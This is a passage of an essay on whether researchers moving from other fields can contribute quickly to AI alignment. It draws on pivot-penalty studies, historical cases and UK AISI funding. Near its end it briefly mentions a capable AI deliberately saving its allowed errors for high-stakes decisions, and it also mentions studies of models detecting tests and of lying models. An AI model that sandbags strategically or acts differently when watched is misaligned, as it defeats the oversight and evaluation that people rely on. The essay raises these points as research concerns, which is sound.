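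Jia and colleagues compared scientists' early topics with their later ones. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* reports that those who moved further went on to produce higher-impact work and published just as many papers. The study doesn't show that moving was the cause, since the most able scientists may feel freest to move, but it does cover careers well past the transition.

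This difference in timing may explain some of the disagreement. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) describes a study that divided biomedical researchers' careers into three-year periods. Researchers were cited more when they specialised within a period, and also when they changed topics between periods. The same review describes another study in which the most productive researchers rarely switched topics early in their careers but often did later. If these patterns hold for alignment, newcomers should move into the field completely and stay for several years, instead of continuing to work partly in their old field or trying a new topic every few months.

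*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning. Those who persisted with their earlier work got fewer citations than others who published on the same topic, in the same year and at the same venue. This fits the idea that a revolution reduces the value of old expertise. However, someone who moved from older machine learning to deep learning could still use most of their mathematics and programming, so they had less to learn than someone coming from philosophy.

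### How much of this carries over to alignment?

Hill and colleagues included only researchers with at least five papers, because someone without earlier work has nothing to pivot from. Most people who start in alignment through a fellowship have no such record. They have no reputation or network to leave behind, so any penalty they face should come only from what they haven't yet learned.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 PhD applications to a large American university. Of the applicants, 38.5 per cent wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by only 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent, about the same effect as having a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

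Once enrolled, students who had changed subject were 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time than classmates who hadn't. But they published about as much, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their cohort. Changing subject therefore seems to slow students down without making their research worse, which is what one would expect from an inherited knowledge burden.

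The university had already chosen the students it thought could cope, so an unselected group might do worse. Xiang and colleagues also can't rule out that another trait, such as a taste for novelty, led these students both to change subject and to leave without finishing.

Alignment research would also be difficult to measure in the way Hill and colleagues did. Some of it appears only as forum posts, which a database of scholarly publications mostly misses. Much of the rest appears at machine-learning conferences, and the database treats each year's proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who cites mostly the latest conference papers can therefore appear to pivot sharply every year without changing topic. The three largest fields that showed no penalty were all in computing. The team thinks this is partly because of how the database treats proceedings, although larger computing fields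 did show a penalty.

Citations are a poor measure of usefulness, especially in a field whose members disagree about what counts as progress. If John Wentworth is right that most alignment researchers work on whatever is easy, they will also cite each other for it, and an outsider with a better idea might get few citations. But the pivot penalty also appears in measures other than academic citations. Companies' share prices rose less on the news of patents with larger pivots, and inventors were less likely to cite papers with larger pivots in their patents. Investors and inventors have less reason than academics to care whether an author belongs to their field, though neither share prices nor patent citations measure how much a result helps make AI systems safe.

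The penalty is also a relative measure, because 5 per cent of papers in any field are hits by definition, whether newcomers need six months or ten years to contribute. The COVID-19 data show that the crime modeller was at a disadvantage because coronavirus specialists were already there. In experimental alignment, a newcomer from philosophy would have to compete with deep-learning researchers, who are in a similar position to those specialists. In theoretical alignment, there may be nobody who starts close to the problem. An outsider there might have years of learning ahead and still face little or no pivot penalty, because everybody else would have to do the same learning.

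## Can a young interdisciplinary field still offer easy discoveries?

Newcomers can use what they have to learn from older fields. Statistics, logic and number theory took generations to build, and a young field has many problems that nobody has tried them on. An outsider who starts years behind might make up for it with one good tool. Inherited knowledge could therefore raise yield, the amount a trained researcher discovers per year, as well as the effort needed to enter the field.

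### Counting the combinations

The economist Martin Weitzman gave this hope a mathematical form. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties to get better ones. With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the pairs multiply much faster than the ideas do. An example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs turn out to be useful. Continued for five rounds, it gives these figures:

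| Round | Ideas at the start | Pairs nobody has tried | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |

The same count shows what a young field gains from its parent fields. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the young field has 20 ideas of its own and four parent fields with 100 ideas each. Its own ideas make only 190 pairs, but they make 20 × 400 = 8,000 pairs with ideas from the parent fields. If 1 per cent of the pairs work, the young field can make about two discoveries by combining its own ideas with each other and 80 by combining them with ideas from its parent fields.

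But a newcomer can try only the pairs they know about. Someone who has learned 5 per cent of each parent knows 20 inherited ideas and can try 400 pairs, which should yield about four discoveries. Someone who has mastered one whole parent can try 2,000 pairs and should find about 20. Each inherited idea adds the same number of pairs, so in this example the only way to get more opportunities is to learn more or work with someone who has.

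Trying a pair also takes time. Weitzman thought that people's ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limited growth. At a month per pair, 8,000 pairs would take 667 person-years. If each parent field had 1,000 ideas instead of 100, there would be ten times as many pairs, and trying them all would take 6,670 person-years, probably more than everyone has spent on alignment so far.

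The value of the best discovery also grows more slowly than the number of combinations. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) treated new combinations as random draws from a distribution in which very good ideas are extremely rare. If the value of an idea follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of *N* ideas has an expected value of about ln *N* + 0.58. This is 5.8 for 190 pairs and 9.6 for 8,000, so having 42 times as many combinations makes the best one only about 1.6 times as good.

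Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombining existing ideas might crowd out fundamentally new ones. Borrowed tools could strengthen John Wentworth's complaint about alignment, since the problems they make easier may not be the ones that matter.

### A virus simple enough for physicists

Molecular biology, quantum computing and public-key cryptography all drew on older fields, and newcomers made important discoveries early in each. Because these are famous successes, they can help explain how a young interdisciplinary field comes to offer easy discoveries, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

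Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, came to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 to work on genetics. He began by reading papers on fruit flies but couldn't follow them. As he recalled in *How It Was*, the terminology had become so specialised that it would have taken him weeks just to learn the words.

Delbrück then met Emory Ellis, who had started with no knowledge of microbiology and taught himself to grow phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis had got his bacteria from a friend and his phages from a litre of Los Angeles sewage. He put the phages on a plate covered with bacteria, and by the next morning each phage had made a hole in the bacteria about a millimetre wide, so anyone could count the viruses by counting the holes. Delbrück gave up his work on fruit flies and joined him.

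In 1943 Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria used phages to settle how bacteria become resistant to them. Contact with a phage might make a few bacteria resistant, or some might already have mutated by chance. Luria realised that the two explanations predict different amounts of variation between separate cultures. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Delbrück sent him a complete mathematical theory two weeks later.

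If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so the number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If mutations happen by chance while a culture is growing, a mutant that appears ten doublings before the test leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resistant bacteria, while one that appears at the last moment leaves only itself. Most cultures should then contain few resistant bacteria and an occasional one should contain a huge number. The variance should therefore exceed the mean, as it did in the experiments.

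A physicist already knew this kind of statistics, and the experiment needed little equipment. The two men were also lucky in their choice of bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that a different strain of *E. coli* might have made the results harder to interpret.

Delbrück then made it easier for others to follow him. Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. He negotiated an agreement to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. In 1945 he began teaching a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State. Students had to pass an admission test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions, but they did not need to be biologists.

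The National Academy of Sciences reports that about 130 people took the first ten phage courses, and at least 30 of them (about 23 per cent) became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high proportion for such a short course, though the people who signed up were already curious about phages. Delbrück thought that few students had become phage researchers, but that many more had learned to read the literature.

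The physicist Seymour Benzer took the course in the summer of 1948, a year after finishing his PhD. It lasted three weeks, and a fellow student had to show him how to hold a pipette. In his oral history, Benzer (2002) describes starting phage research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory within months of the course. But he developed his best-known work, a method for mapping the inside of a gene, at least four years after the course, having spent two years in Delbrück's group and one in Paris.

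### Four lectures of quantum mechanics

Quantum computing uses one of the hardest subjects in physics, yet computer scientists who knew no physics have made important contributions to it. *From Cbits to Qbits* describes how Mermin taught computer scientists the quantum mechanics they needed in four or five lectures. When he told the director of a physics institute about this, the director objected that nothing taught after so short an introduction could have serious intellectual content, because physicists take years to get a feeling for quantum mechanics.

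Mermin answered that physicists spend most of those years learning to describe particles moving through continuous space and to judge which features of a messy experiment they can leave out of a model. An algorithm designer can skip both because they start with a finished model containing a finite number of very simple parts.

Each part is a qubit, the quantum version of a bit. Its state is a vector

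α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Before that, a program can change the state with operations that keep the vector's length at 1. The Hadamard operation, for instance, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to |0⟩ gives a qubit that is equally likely to read 0 or 1. Applying it again gives

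½(|0⟩ + |1⟩) + ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩) = |0⟩.

The two |1⟩ terms cancel, so measuring the qubit now always gives 0, whereas a coin flipped twice would still be random. Quantum algorithms arrange many such cancellations so that measurement is likely to give a useful answer. According to Mermin, a few more rules of this kind are all the quantum mechanics one needs for Peter Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers.

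Four lectures were enough partly because the students already knew a lot of mathematics. Mermin quotes a computer scientist who was relieved to find that the physicists' strange symbols were "just vectors". Someone who didn't know what a vector was would have needed a course in linear algebra first. Shor's algorithm also required number theory, which isn't part of quantum mechanics. Mermin says people who want to build a quantum computer still need many years of experience with the physics.

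Mermin was describing his own course and didn't measure what his students could do afterwards. *The interdisciplinary quantum information classroom* (2022) cites research showing that students often give up the classical picture of the world only partly, and bit by bit, and suggests the same happens in quantum information courses.

The easy entry also depended on earlier work by people who knew the physics. The physicist David Deutsch described a general quantum computer in 1985. By the time Shor, a mathematician, published his algorithm in 1994, newcomers no longer had to work out for themselves which parts of quantum mechanics mattered for computation.

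### An undergraduate with no references

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle was a computer science undergraduate at Berkeley with no particular background in cryptography. For a course on computer security, he wondered how two people could communicate secretly if an enemy already knew everything they knew and could listen to every message. He first tried to prove that it was impossible. He could prove it if both people behaved predictably, but not if they could choose random numbers. Merkle (2002) recalls in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)* that he had the outline of a solution within a few days.

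The only special tool was a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Merkle knew that it could protect passwords. In his original scheme, one person picks *N* random numbers from *N*² possibilities, applies the function to each and sends the results. The other person tries random numbers until one gives a matching result. Each try has about a 1 in *N* chance of matching, so this takes about *N* tries. Both people now know the same secret number. An eavesdropper has seen only the function's outputs and may have to try all *N*² possibilities.

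If *N* is a million and each party can make a million tries a second, the two people each need about a second, while the eavesdropper may need more than eleven days. Merkle (1974) introduced the method in *Project Proposal* with the words "No, I am not joking".

Merkle's lecturer rejected the proposal, and Merkle dropped the course. A journal rejected the paper in 1975 after a referee wrote that it was outside the mainstream of cryptography. The editor was particularly bothered that it cited no literature, but Merkle points out that there was none to cite. The journal finally published it in 1978. By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had made the idea famous with a paper of their own. Merkle notes in *The development of Public Key Cryptography* that even Diffie had once been convinced the problem was unsolvable, and had persuaded one of Merkle's friends of this.

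In this case an expert's training may have been a disadvantage. Cryptographers had learned never to send information about a key in the open, and the referee cited this rule in rejecting Merkle's paper. Merkle hadn't learned the rule, so he asked whether it was always true. He still needed to understand one-way functions and think carefully about what an attacker could do, both of which a computer science student was well placed to learn.

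Merkle's method was too inefficient for most uses, because an attacker could break it with only the square of the users' effort. Better schemes needed more mathematics. Diffie and Hellman used arithmetic with remainders, where raising a number to a power is easy and working backwards is believed to be very hard. Merkle went on to write a thesis on the subject, which he called "virgin territory". It included a system based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke the basic version in 1982, several years after Merkle and Hellman devised it. Researchers in a new field can produce a clever defence quickly and find out only much later that it doesn't work.

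### Why quantum mechanics was different

Heisenberg and his contemporaries also made discoveries when they were young, but they had a different advantage. Jones and Weinberg described how a new theory had made some of the older physics less necessary. In an interview for Live Science's *The Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Modern Life*, Weinberg suggested that they may even have done better partly because they had never learned the older physics.

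Molecular biology, quantum computing and cryptography didn't make their parent fields obsolete in this way. Fruit fly genetics remained correct after Delbrück gave up reading about it, and quantum computing uses ordinary quantum mechanics. Newcomers entered these fields quickly because someone had found a problem that required only a little of the older knowledge.

An applied field that combines several active disciplines can't expect much of the relief from inherited knowledge that early quantum physicists had. Quantum mechanics replaced the older theory of atoms because it explained the same subject. A successful theory of alignment would explain how to make AI systems do what people intend, but it wouldn't replace statistics, logic or number theory. Alignment researchers would still use these subjects to test and apply the theory, and the many people who work in them for other reasons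 keep adding to them.

Applied researchers also have less freedom to choose a simple object of study. Delbrück could replace the fruit fly with a virus because he wanted to understand genes in general. Someone trying to make a particular kind of AI system safe must eventually study that system, however complicated it is. COVID-19 researchers likewise had to study a particular virus, and those who already knew a related one did better.

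### Few people and few angles

Irving is optimistic about alignment partly because people have tried so little so far, a few thousand person-years on a handful of approaches. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he argues that theoretical computer science has often changed suddenly after a single new idea. His examples include public-key cryptography and the PCP theorem, which shows how to rewrite a mathematical proof so that a checker who reads only a few random bits of it will probably notice if it is wrong. The problems looked hopeless before such results. A new framing of alignment might make the problem tractable in the same way, or show that some promising approaches can never work.

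A rule of probability supports part of this argument. Suppose each new angle has the same unknown chance of transforming the field, and that before anyone tries, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *k* failures, the chance that the next angle succeeds is 1/(*k* + 2), which is about 8 per cent after 10 failures and 1 per cent after 100. A new angle is therefore more likely to succeed on a problem where few have been tried than on one where a hundred have failed. The percentages themselves mean little, because the starting assumption is optimistic and there may be no transforming idea to find.

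The number of person-years is less encouraging when compared with phage research. Delbrück's first phage meeting, in 1947, drew eight people. If all 130 students from the first ten courses had worked on phages full-time for all ten years, they would have contributed 1,300 person-years, and the true figure must have been far lower. Yet by 1952 the field had produced strong evidence that genes are made of DNA. *Lessons from bacteriophages part 1* (Asija and Teschke, 2018) lists that experiment among fundamental discoveries. Alignment researchers have probably spent more time than this without any result that the whole field accepts as comparable.

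This comparison is somewhat unfair to alignment. Much alignment work is recent, and capable language models have existed for only a few years. Phage researchers could also rely on a lot of existing biochemistry. But a small total investment is weak evidence that easy discoveries remain, since the early phage group achieved a lot with a smaller one.

Irving doesn't expect one idea to be enough. His example is combining scalable oversight with methods that look inside the model. Oversight alone might miss that a model has learned a shortcut, and people who look inside still need a way to decide which behaviour is good. If a solution needs several ideas that fit together, a newcomer can discover one without knowing all the others, but somebody has to understand how they connect.

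### Two borrowed tools

Alignment researchers have already borrowed sparse coding from neuroscience and singular learning theory from statistics and algebraic geometry. The two depend on very different amounts of mathematics.

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why many cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. They had a program learn a set of patterns that it could combine, only a few at a time, to rebuild small patches of photographs. The patterns it learned looked like edges.

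Language models pose a related problem. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere applied sparse coding to this problem with the sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Neel Nanda has since lost some interest in. Leaving out some details, it turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of features *f* and then tries to rebuild *x*:

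*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *c*), x̂ = *Df*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts *E*, *c* and *D* to minimise

|*x* − x̂|² + μ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes active features, so the network learns to use few at a time.

A newcomer who can train a probe can learn to train a small sparse autoencoder with little extra study, and doesn't need to know how the visual cortex works. Results also came fast. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. The next year, they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model, and when they strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

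Sparse autoencoders let newcomers find many new things within two years, but researchers took longer to find out how useful the method was for safety. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported that probes using sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and the team then gave the method a lower priority. It did not give developers a reliable way to tell whether a model is safe.

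Singular learning theory requires much more mathematical background. Statisticians usually penalise a model for having many parameters, because such a model can fit accidental patterns in the data. For a model with *d* parameters and *n* data points, a standard penalty is (*d*/2) log *n*. Sumio Watanabe showed that for neural networks the main term of the penalty is λ log *n*, where λ can be much smaller than *d*/2.

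If the right answer is always 0, the model *y* = *abx* is perfect whenever *a* or *b* is 0, so its perfect settings form two crossing lines. It has two parameters, so *d*/2 is 1, but λ is ½. The lines cross at a singularity, where the usual statistical approximations fail. Large networks have far more complicated sets of equally good settings, and Watanabe handled them with a theorem in algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964.

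Following that proof takes graduate mathematics, probably a year or two of study for someone who knows only calculus and linear algebra. Using the theory takes much less. In 2023, researchers published a practical way to estimate λ for a trained network by varying its parameters slightly and measuring how much worse it performs. Someone who knows deep learning well can run the estimate without understanding Hironaka's theorem, just as Mermin's students could design algorithms without knowing how to build a quantum computer. However, they may not notice when the theory's assumptions fail.

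So far, the clearest results come from small models. Changes in the estimated λ during training can reveal stages in which a model learns new abilities, including some that are hard to see from its overall error. In October 2025, Irving still described the theory as one of many bets on understanding models from the inside. It isn't yet a standard safety check for the large models that companies release.

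Both tools became easy to use only after experts turned them into something other people could run. Two examples are too few to show whether tools that are easier to borrow do better, especially since researchers chose these two because they looked promising. But they show that a newcomer can sometimes use a deep result from an old field after learning very little of that field, even if developing the tool required knowing much more of it.

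### What an easy start requires

A young interdisciplinary field will probably start easily if somebody has stated a good problem that requires knowing only a small part of the older fields. It also helps if newcomers can test ideas quickly and researchers agree on what counts as success. The early fields met these conditions to different degrees, and alignment meets them only in some areas.

| Field | How much older knowledge did a newcomer need? | How fast could they test an idea? | Did people agree on success? |
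|---|---|---|---|
| Phage genetics | Some mathematics and basic laboratory technique | Overnight for many experiments | Mostly |
| Quantum algorithms | Linear algebra, with more mathematics for some problems | As fast as they could work out a proof | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography | Basic computer science at first, then number theory | Days to design a scheme, years to trust it | Yes, once they understood the problem |
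| Experimental alignment | Programming and some deep learning | Often days | Only for narrow questions |
| Theoretical alignment | Often a great deal, and hard to predict | Rarely fast | Often not |

Experimental alignment comes closest to phage genetics. Researchers can share openly available models, much as Delbrück's group shared seven phages, and they can often train and question a model within days. Emergent misalignment shows that this work can still produce surprising discoveries. But researchers can agree more easily that a model gave a strange answer than on what the answer means. Ellis and Delbrück could count the holes in a plate, whereas researchers who study lying models don't always agree on which replies are lies.

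A newcomer can understand some problems in theoretical alignment after learning a little mathematics. For example, anyone who has learned the relevant logic can check whether the two FairBots cooperate. Most of the larger questions don't yet have such a clear form. Irving wants researchers to write them down precisely, in the language of each discipline whose help they need, and to say what each version leaves out. He thinks alignment needs more "spherical cows", the physicists' joking name for highly simplified models.

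Even a clear problem may not quickly yield useful results if alignment is a contest with a capable opponent. In Irving's Adversaria, a newcomer's safeguard could look sound for years and then fail, as Merkle's second system did. In Basinland, partial solutions can add up, so even imperfect early results are more likely to remain useful. Discoveries could be equally easy to make in both worlds, but far fewer of those made in Adversaria would help make AI systems safe.

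## Can the knowledge be divided among specialists or taught faster?

The inherited burden would matter much less if no single person had to carry all of it. Researchers can divide it by working in teams, where each member knows one field well and relies on the others for the rest. Or somebody who knows alignment can restate one of its problems in the terms of an older field, so that a specialist can work on it without an alignment background. Either way, somebody still has to know enough about several fields to set up the problem and judge whether the answer helps. With better teaching, everyone still learns the material but in less time.

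### Problems restated for specialists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a large attempt at translation with the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with partners in government, industry and philanthropy. The call for proposals from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2025) lists eleven areas. Six are information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and cognitive science. The other five, which include interpretability and benchmark design, are closer to machine learning. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the organisers deliberately chose areas they think the AI safety community underrates.

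UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups its questions by discipline, so readers can go straight to the ones for their field. One question for complexity theorists, in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is when methods in which humans or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones have desirable equilibria. An equilibrium is an outcome where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

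Alignment theorists often use complexity theory to model bounded rationality, or how agents make decisions when their time and computing power are limited. UK AISI asks economists whether other approaches, perhaps from behavioural economics, would predict different behaviour from powerful AI, and includes a note explaining why the answer matters for safety.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and had chosen 60 by early 2026. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, an average of about £450,000 per project. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million for individual grants. AISI had planned another round for summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

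One of the grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. Part of their project concerns what an AI system should remember. Developers can deliberately make a system forget something, which employers can't do with staff, so the economists may find ways to shape behaviour that their field has had little reason to study.

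These figures show that specialists will apply, but not that translation lets them contribute without learning about alignment. AISI hasn't said how many of the recipients were new to the field, and some clearly weren't. LawZero, for example, is a non-profit that already works on safe AI. A grant at the ELLIS Institute (2026) pays five researchers to study for two years whether models can detect when they are being tested, which is also a familiar topic in AI safety. It is too early to judge the results.

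### A coin at the end of the level

In September 2026, Levine invited mathematicians to work on eight open problems, grouped by branch of mathematics and meant for people with no experience of AI safety. The last problem comes from a video game in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still tended to run to the right-hand end. It had learned to move right, which during training was the same as going to the coin.

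Levine reduces the game to a line. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play, and the coin is in a random place in a fraction ε of the training games. The mathematician has to find the probability that the trained network runs to the right when it should go to the coin. The answer may depend on ε, the number of neurons and how the network receives its information.

A simpler version, without the hidden layer, can be solved on paper. Suppose that ε is 0 and that the agent receives two numbers. The first, *d*, is the number of steps to the coin, and is negative if the coin is to the left. The second is a constant, *B*. The agent computes

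score = *w*₁*d* + *w*₂*B*

and moves right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. In training, *d* is always at least 1 and the correct move is always to the right.

Training adjusts the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ to reduce the logistic loss, which here is log(1 + e^(−score)). A higher score always reduces the loss, so the weights keep growing, but by a known theorem their ratio approaches the one that maximizes the lowest score in the training data for weights of a given overall size. The lowest score occurs at *d* = 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ approach the ratio 1 to *B*, and the score becomes proportional to *d* + *B*².

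When the coin is four steps to the left, *d* is −4. If *B* is 1, the score is proportional to −3 and the agent goes to the coin. If *B* is 3, the score is proportional to 5 and the agent moves away from the coin. The two agents trained on the same games and differ only in the size of a constant. The starting weights make no difference in the long run.

Understanding the coin problem takes calculus, some linear algebra and a few definitions. Levine's glossary has only 23 terms, and the problem uses perhaps half a dozen of them. Mathematicians can therefore start work on it within a day or so, although solving it may take much longer. According to Levine, the problem is open even for a network with two hidden neurons.

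### What a translation can leave out

A mathematician could solve the coin problem without helping anybody build a safer system. The mathematician is given the two possible goals, but the developers of a language model don't know which unintended goals would fit their training data. Developers training a system on the coin game also can't fix the problem by moving the coin in some games unless they have already realised that its position matters.

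Someone who doesn't know why the question matters may also replace it with an easier one. A mathematician might start with networks that have infinitely many neurons, because there are good tools for studying them. Levine points out that in the standard results for such networks, as in the simple case above, the starting weights don't matter. They might matter in a real network, and developers would want to know whether two training runs could produce systems with different goals. A theorem about infinite networks could be correct and interesting without answering that question.

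The research agenda *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* gives a similar example from learning theory. Suppose a theorist proves that a system makes the wrong decision at most once in 10,000, which allows 100 mistakes in a million decisions. Learning theorists usually assume that mistakes are spread at random, in which case most would probably be minor. But a sufficiently capable system might choose when to fail and save its 100 mistakes for the decisions that matter most. The proof would be the same in both cases, and only a reader who had thought about misaligned AI would notice the difference.

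Irving's advice to state what each formal version of a problem leaves out would help with this. AISI also offers grant recipients an alignment researcher to discuss their ideas with throughout the project. This is probably a better safeguard than a written explanation, because specialists can ask whether a change that seems harmless to them would ruin the result. But someone with an alignment background still has to follow each project.

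### Three people with three jobs

John Wentworth tried dividing the work within teams at the MATS fellowship in summer 2022. *MATS Models* describes teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator" (a cross between a distiller and a facilitator). Wentworth chose these roles because people with even two of the skills are hard to find.

Theorists and experimentalists need each other because there are too many possible theories to test one by one. Picking one theory from a million takes about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is about a million. An experiment with a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit. Theorists can rule out large groups of theories at once by working out what to look at. Experimentalists can look for measurements that reveal more than a yes or no, and may notice something nobody thought to ask about.

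The facilitator helps the theorist turn a vague idea into a precise one. In Wentworth's example, someone wants ten people to come to a party on the same night. The invitations must all give the same time and place, which suggests that an agent's actions have to be consistent with each other to bring about one unlikely outcome. The facilitator keeps asking for concrete examples and repeats the idea back, but doesn't suggest improvements, because it is easy to accidentally replace an early intuition with someone else's. The facilitator also writes up the results for other people.

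Members of these teams still have to learn from each other. Wentworth wants everyone to do every job some of the time, so that they understand what the others are doing. Each person is responsible for making sure their own part gets done, but doesn't always have to do it themselves. Each member therefore needs less expertise, but still has to know something about all three jobs.

Wentworth describes methods that were still being tested and gives no results showing whether these teams did better than others. The jobs also don't correspond to parent fields. A theorist and an experimentalist might together know mathematics and deep learning, but building a lie detector also requires philosophy, statistics and security.

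Adding specialists may not help. Wentworth thinks that at most three people can actively work on the same thing at once, and that larger groups have to split the work into separate parts. If that is right, the larger teams that Jones's model predicts for deeper fields would work well only on problems that divide cleanly. For other problems, each member would have to learn more.

### Specialists did better when mathematics sped up

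Whether researchers should specialise may depend on how fast their field is changing. Teodoridis and colleagues (2019) found this by studying the opening up of Soviet mathematics, using papers from 1980 to 2000 by 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union.

To tell specialists from generalists, the team looked at how each person's papers from the 1980s were divided among 33 subfields:

diversification = 1 − √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₃₃²)

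Each *p* is the share of a person's papers in one subfield. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0 and counts as a specialist, while someone who split their papers equally between two scores 0.29. The study counted the top tenth as generalists, and that tenth began at about 0.29, so a generalist was often someone who worked in two or three areas of pure mathematics.

The researchers counted each paper as one plus the number of citations it received, and compared people's output before and after the collapse. In areas where little changed, specialists fell 22 per cent behind generalists. In the areas with the most new Soviet work, specialists gained 83 per cent relative to that difference. Combining the estimates gives the following picture, with generalists in slow areas set at 100 and earlier differences between people removed:

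| | Slow areas | Fast areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

In fast-moving areas, specialists ended up about 43 per cent ahead of generalists, mostly because generalists did worse there. Specialists in these areas did only moderately better than specialists elsewhere.

Experimental alignment certainly moves fast, but a new AI model can make some of specialists' knowledge out of date, whereas the Soviet results added to what specialists already knew. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that their result may not hold during scientific revolutions, when specialists' old methods may stop working. Some of the fast changes in alignment are probably more like those revolutions.

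The change in collaboration could be a bigger problem. In fast-moving areas, specialists worked more with other specialists and less with generalists, while in slow-moving areas they worked more with generalists. If alignment follows the same pattern, its specialists will be least inclined to work with generalists when the field is moving fastest. That may help each specialist publish, but it would leave fewer people able to combine their results.

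### Separate vocabularies and communities

Division of labour also works badly if the specialists don't understand each other. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) describe a split between researchers who study what models do and those who study what happens inside them. They quote complaints in earlier reviews about "diverging terminology" and groups that overlook each other's work. They don't measure how wide the split is, and some work already crosses it. For instance, the comparison of lie detectors included both probes and a method that asks the model unrelated questions.

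The split between AI safety and AI ethics is better documented. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 relevant papers. Safety researchers tend to use "alignment" to mean control over a system's behaviour, while ethics researchers use it to ask whose values the system serves. The two groups also use different terms for related problems. Safety researchers study interpretability and ethics researchers study transparency, though both want to understand how opaque systems reach their outputs.

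Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. They also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs of researchers from opposite camps were connected within five co-author steps, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the camp labels at random.

The two communities are clearly separate, but perhaps not as isolated as the first figure suggests. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both lists of keywords. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. The figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this apparent dependence on a few people arises because a few people in any such network have many co-authors. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears, and people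 can read each other's work without writing papers together.

Surveys can show why people don't collaborate. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research with human participants, such as surveys, experiments and interviews. Alignment needs such research whenever a safety method relies on human judgement, as debate does.

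Technical researchers, who made up 32 of the 93, collaborated across disciplines less often than those who work on governance or on AI's effects in society. They also saw less advantage in studying people than those who work on AI's effects in society. But people in every group wanted to do more research with human participants than they were doing. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Lack of collaborators scored 1.7. One interviewee thought a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000.

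Unfamiliar methods were also an obstacle. Technical researchers rated their uncertainty about how to do such studies at 1.9, compared with 0.9 for researchers who study AI's effects in society. A collaborator could supply the missing knowledge, but one interviewee said it was hard to put the two kinds of expert in touch.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through an interdisciplinary conference, and the people who agreed to interviews were likely already interested in human research. The sample therefore probably makes the field look more open to collaboration than it is, which makes the low rate of collaboration among the technical researchers more striking.

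Putting people from several fields on the same project doesn't guarantee they will use each other's knowledge. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where researchers add human participants to make a study look valid without doing the work properly. A technical team could treat a philosopher the same way, by asking for a definition of lying only after the labels are fixed.

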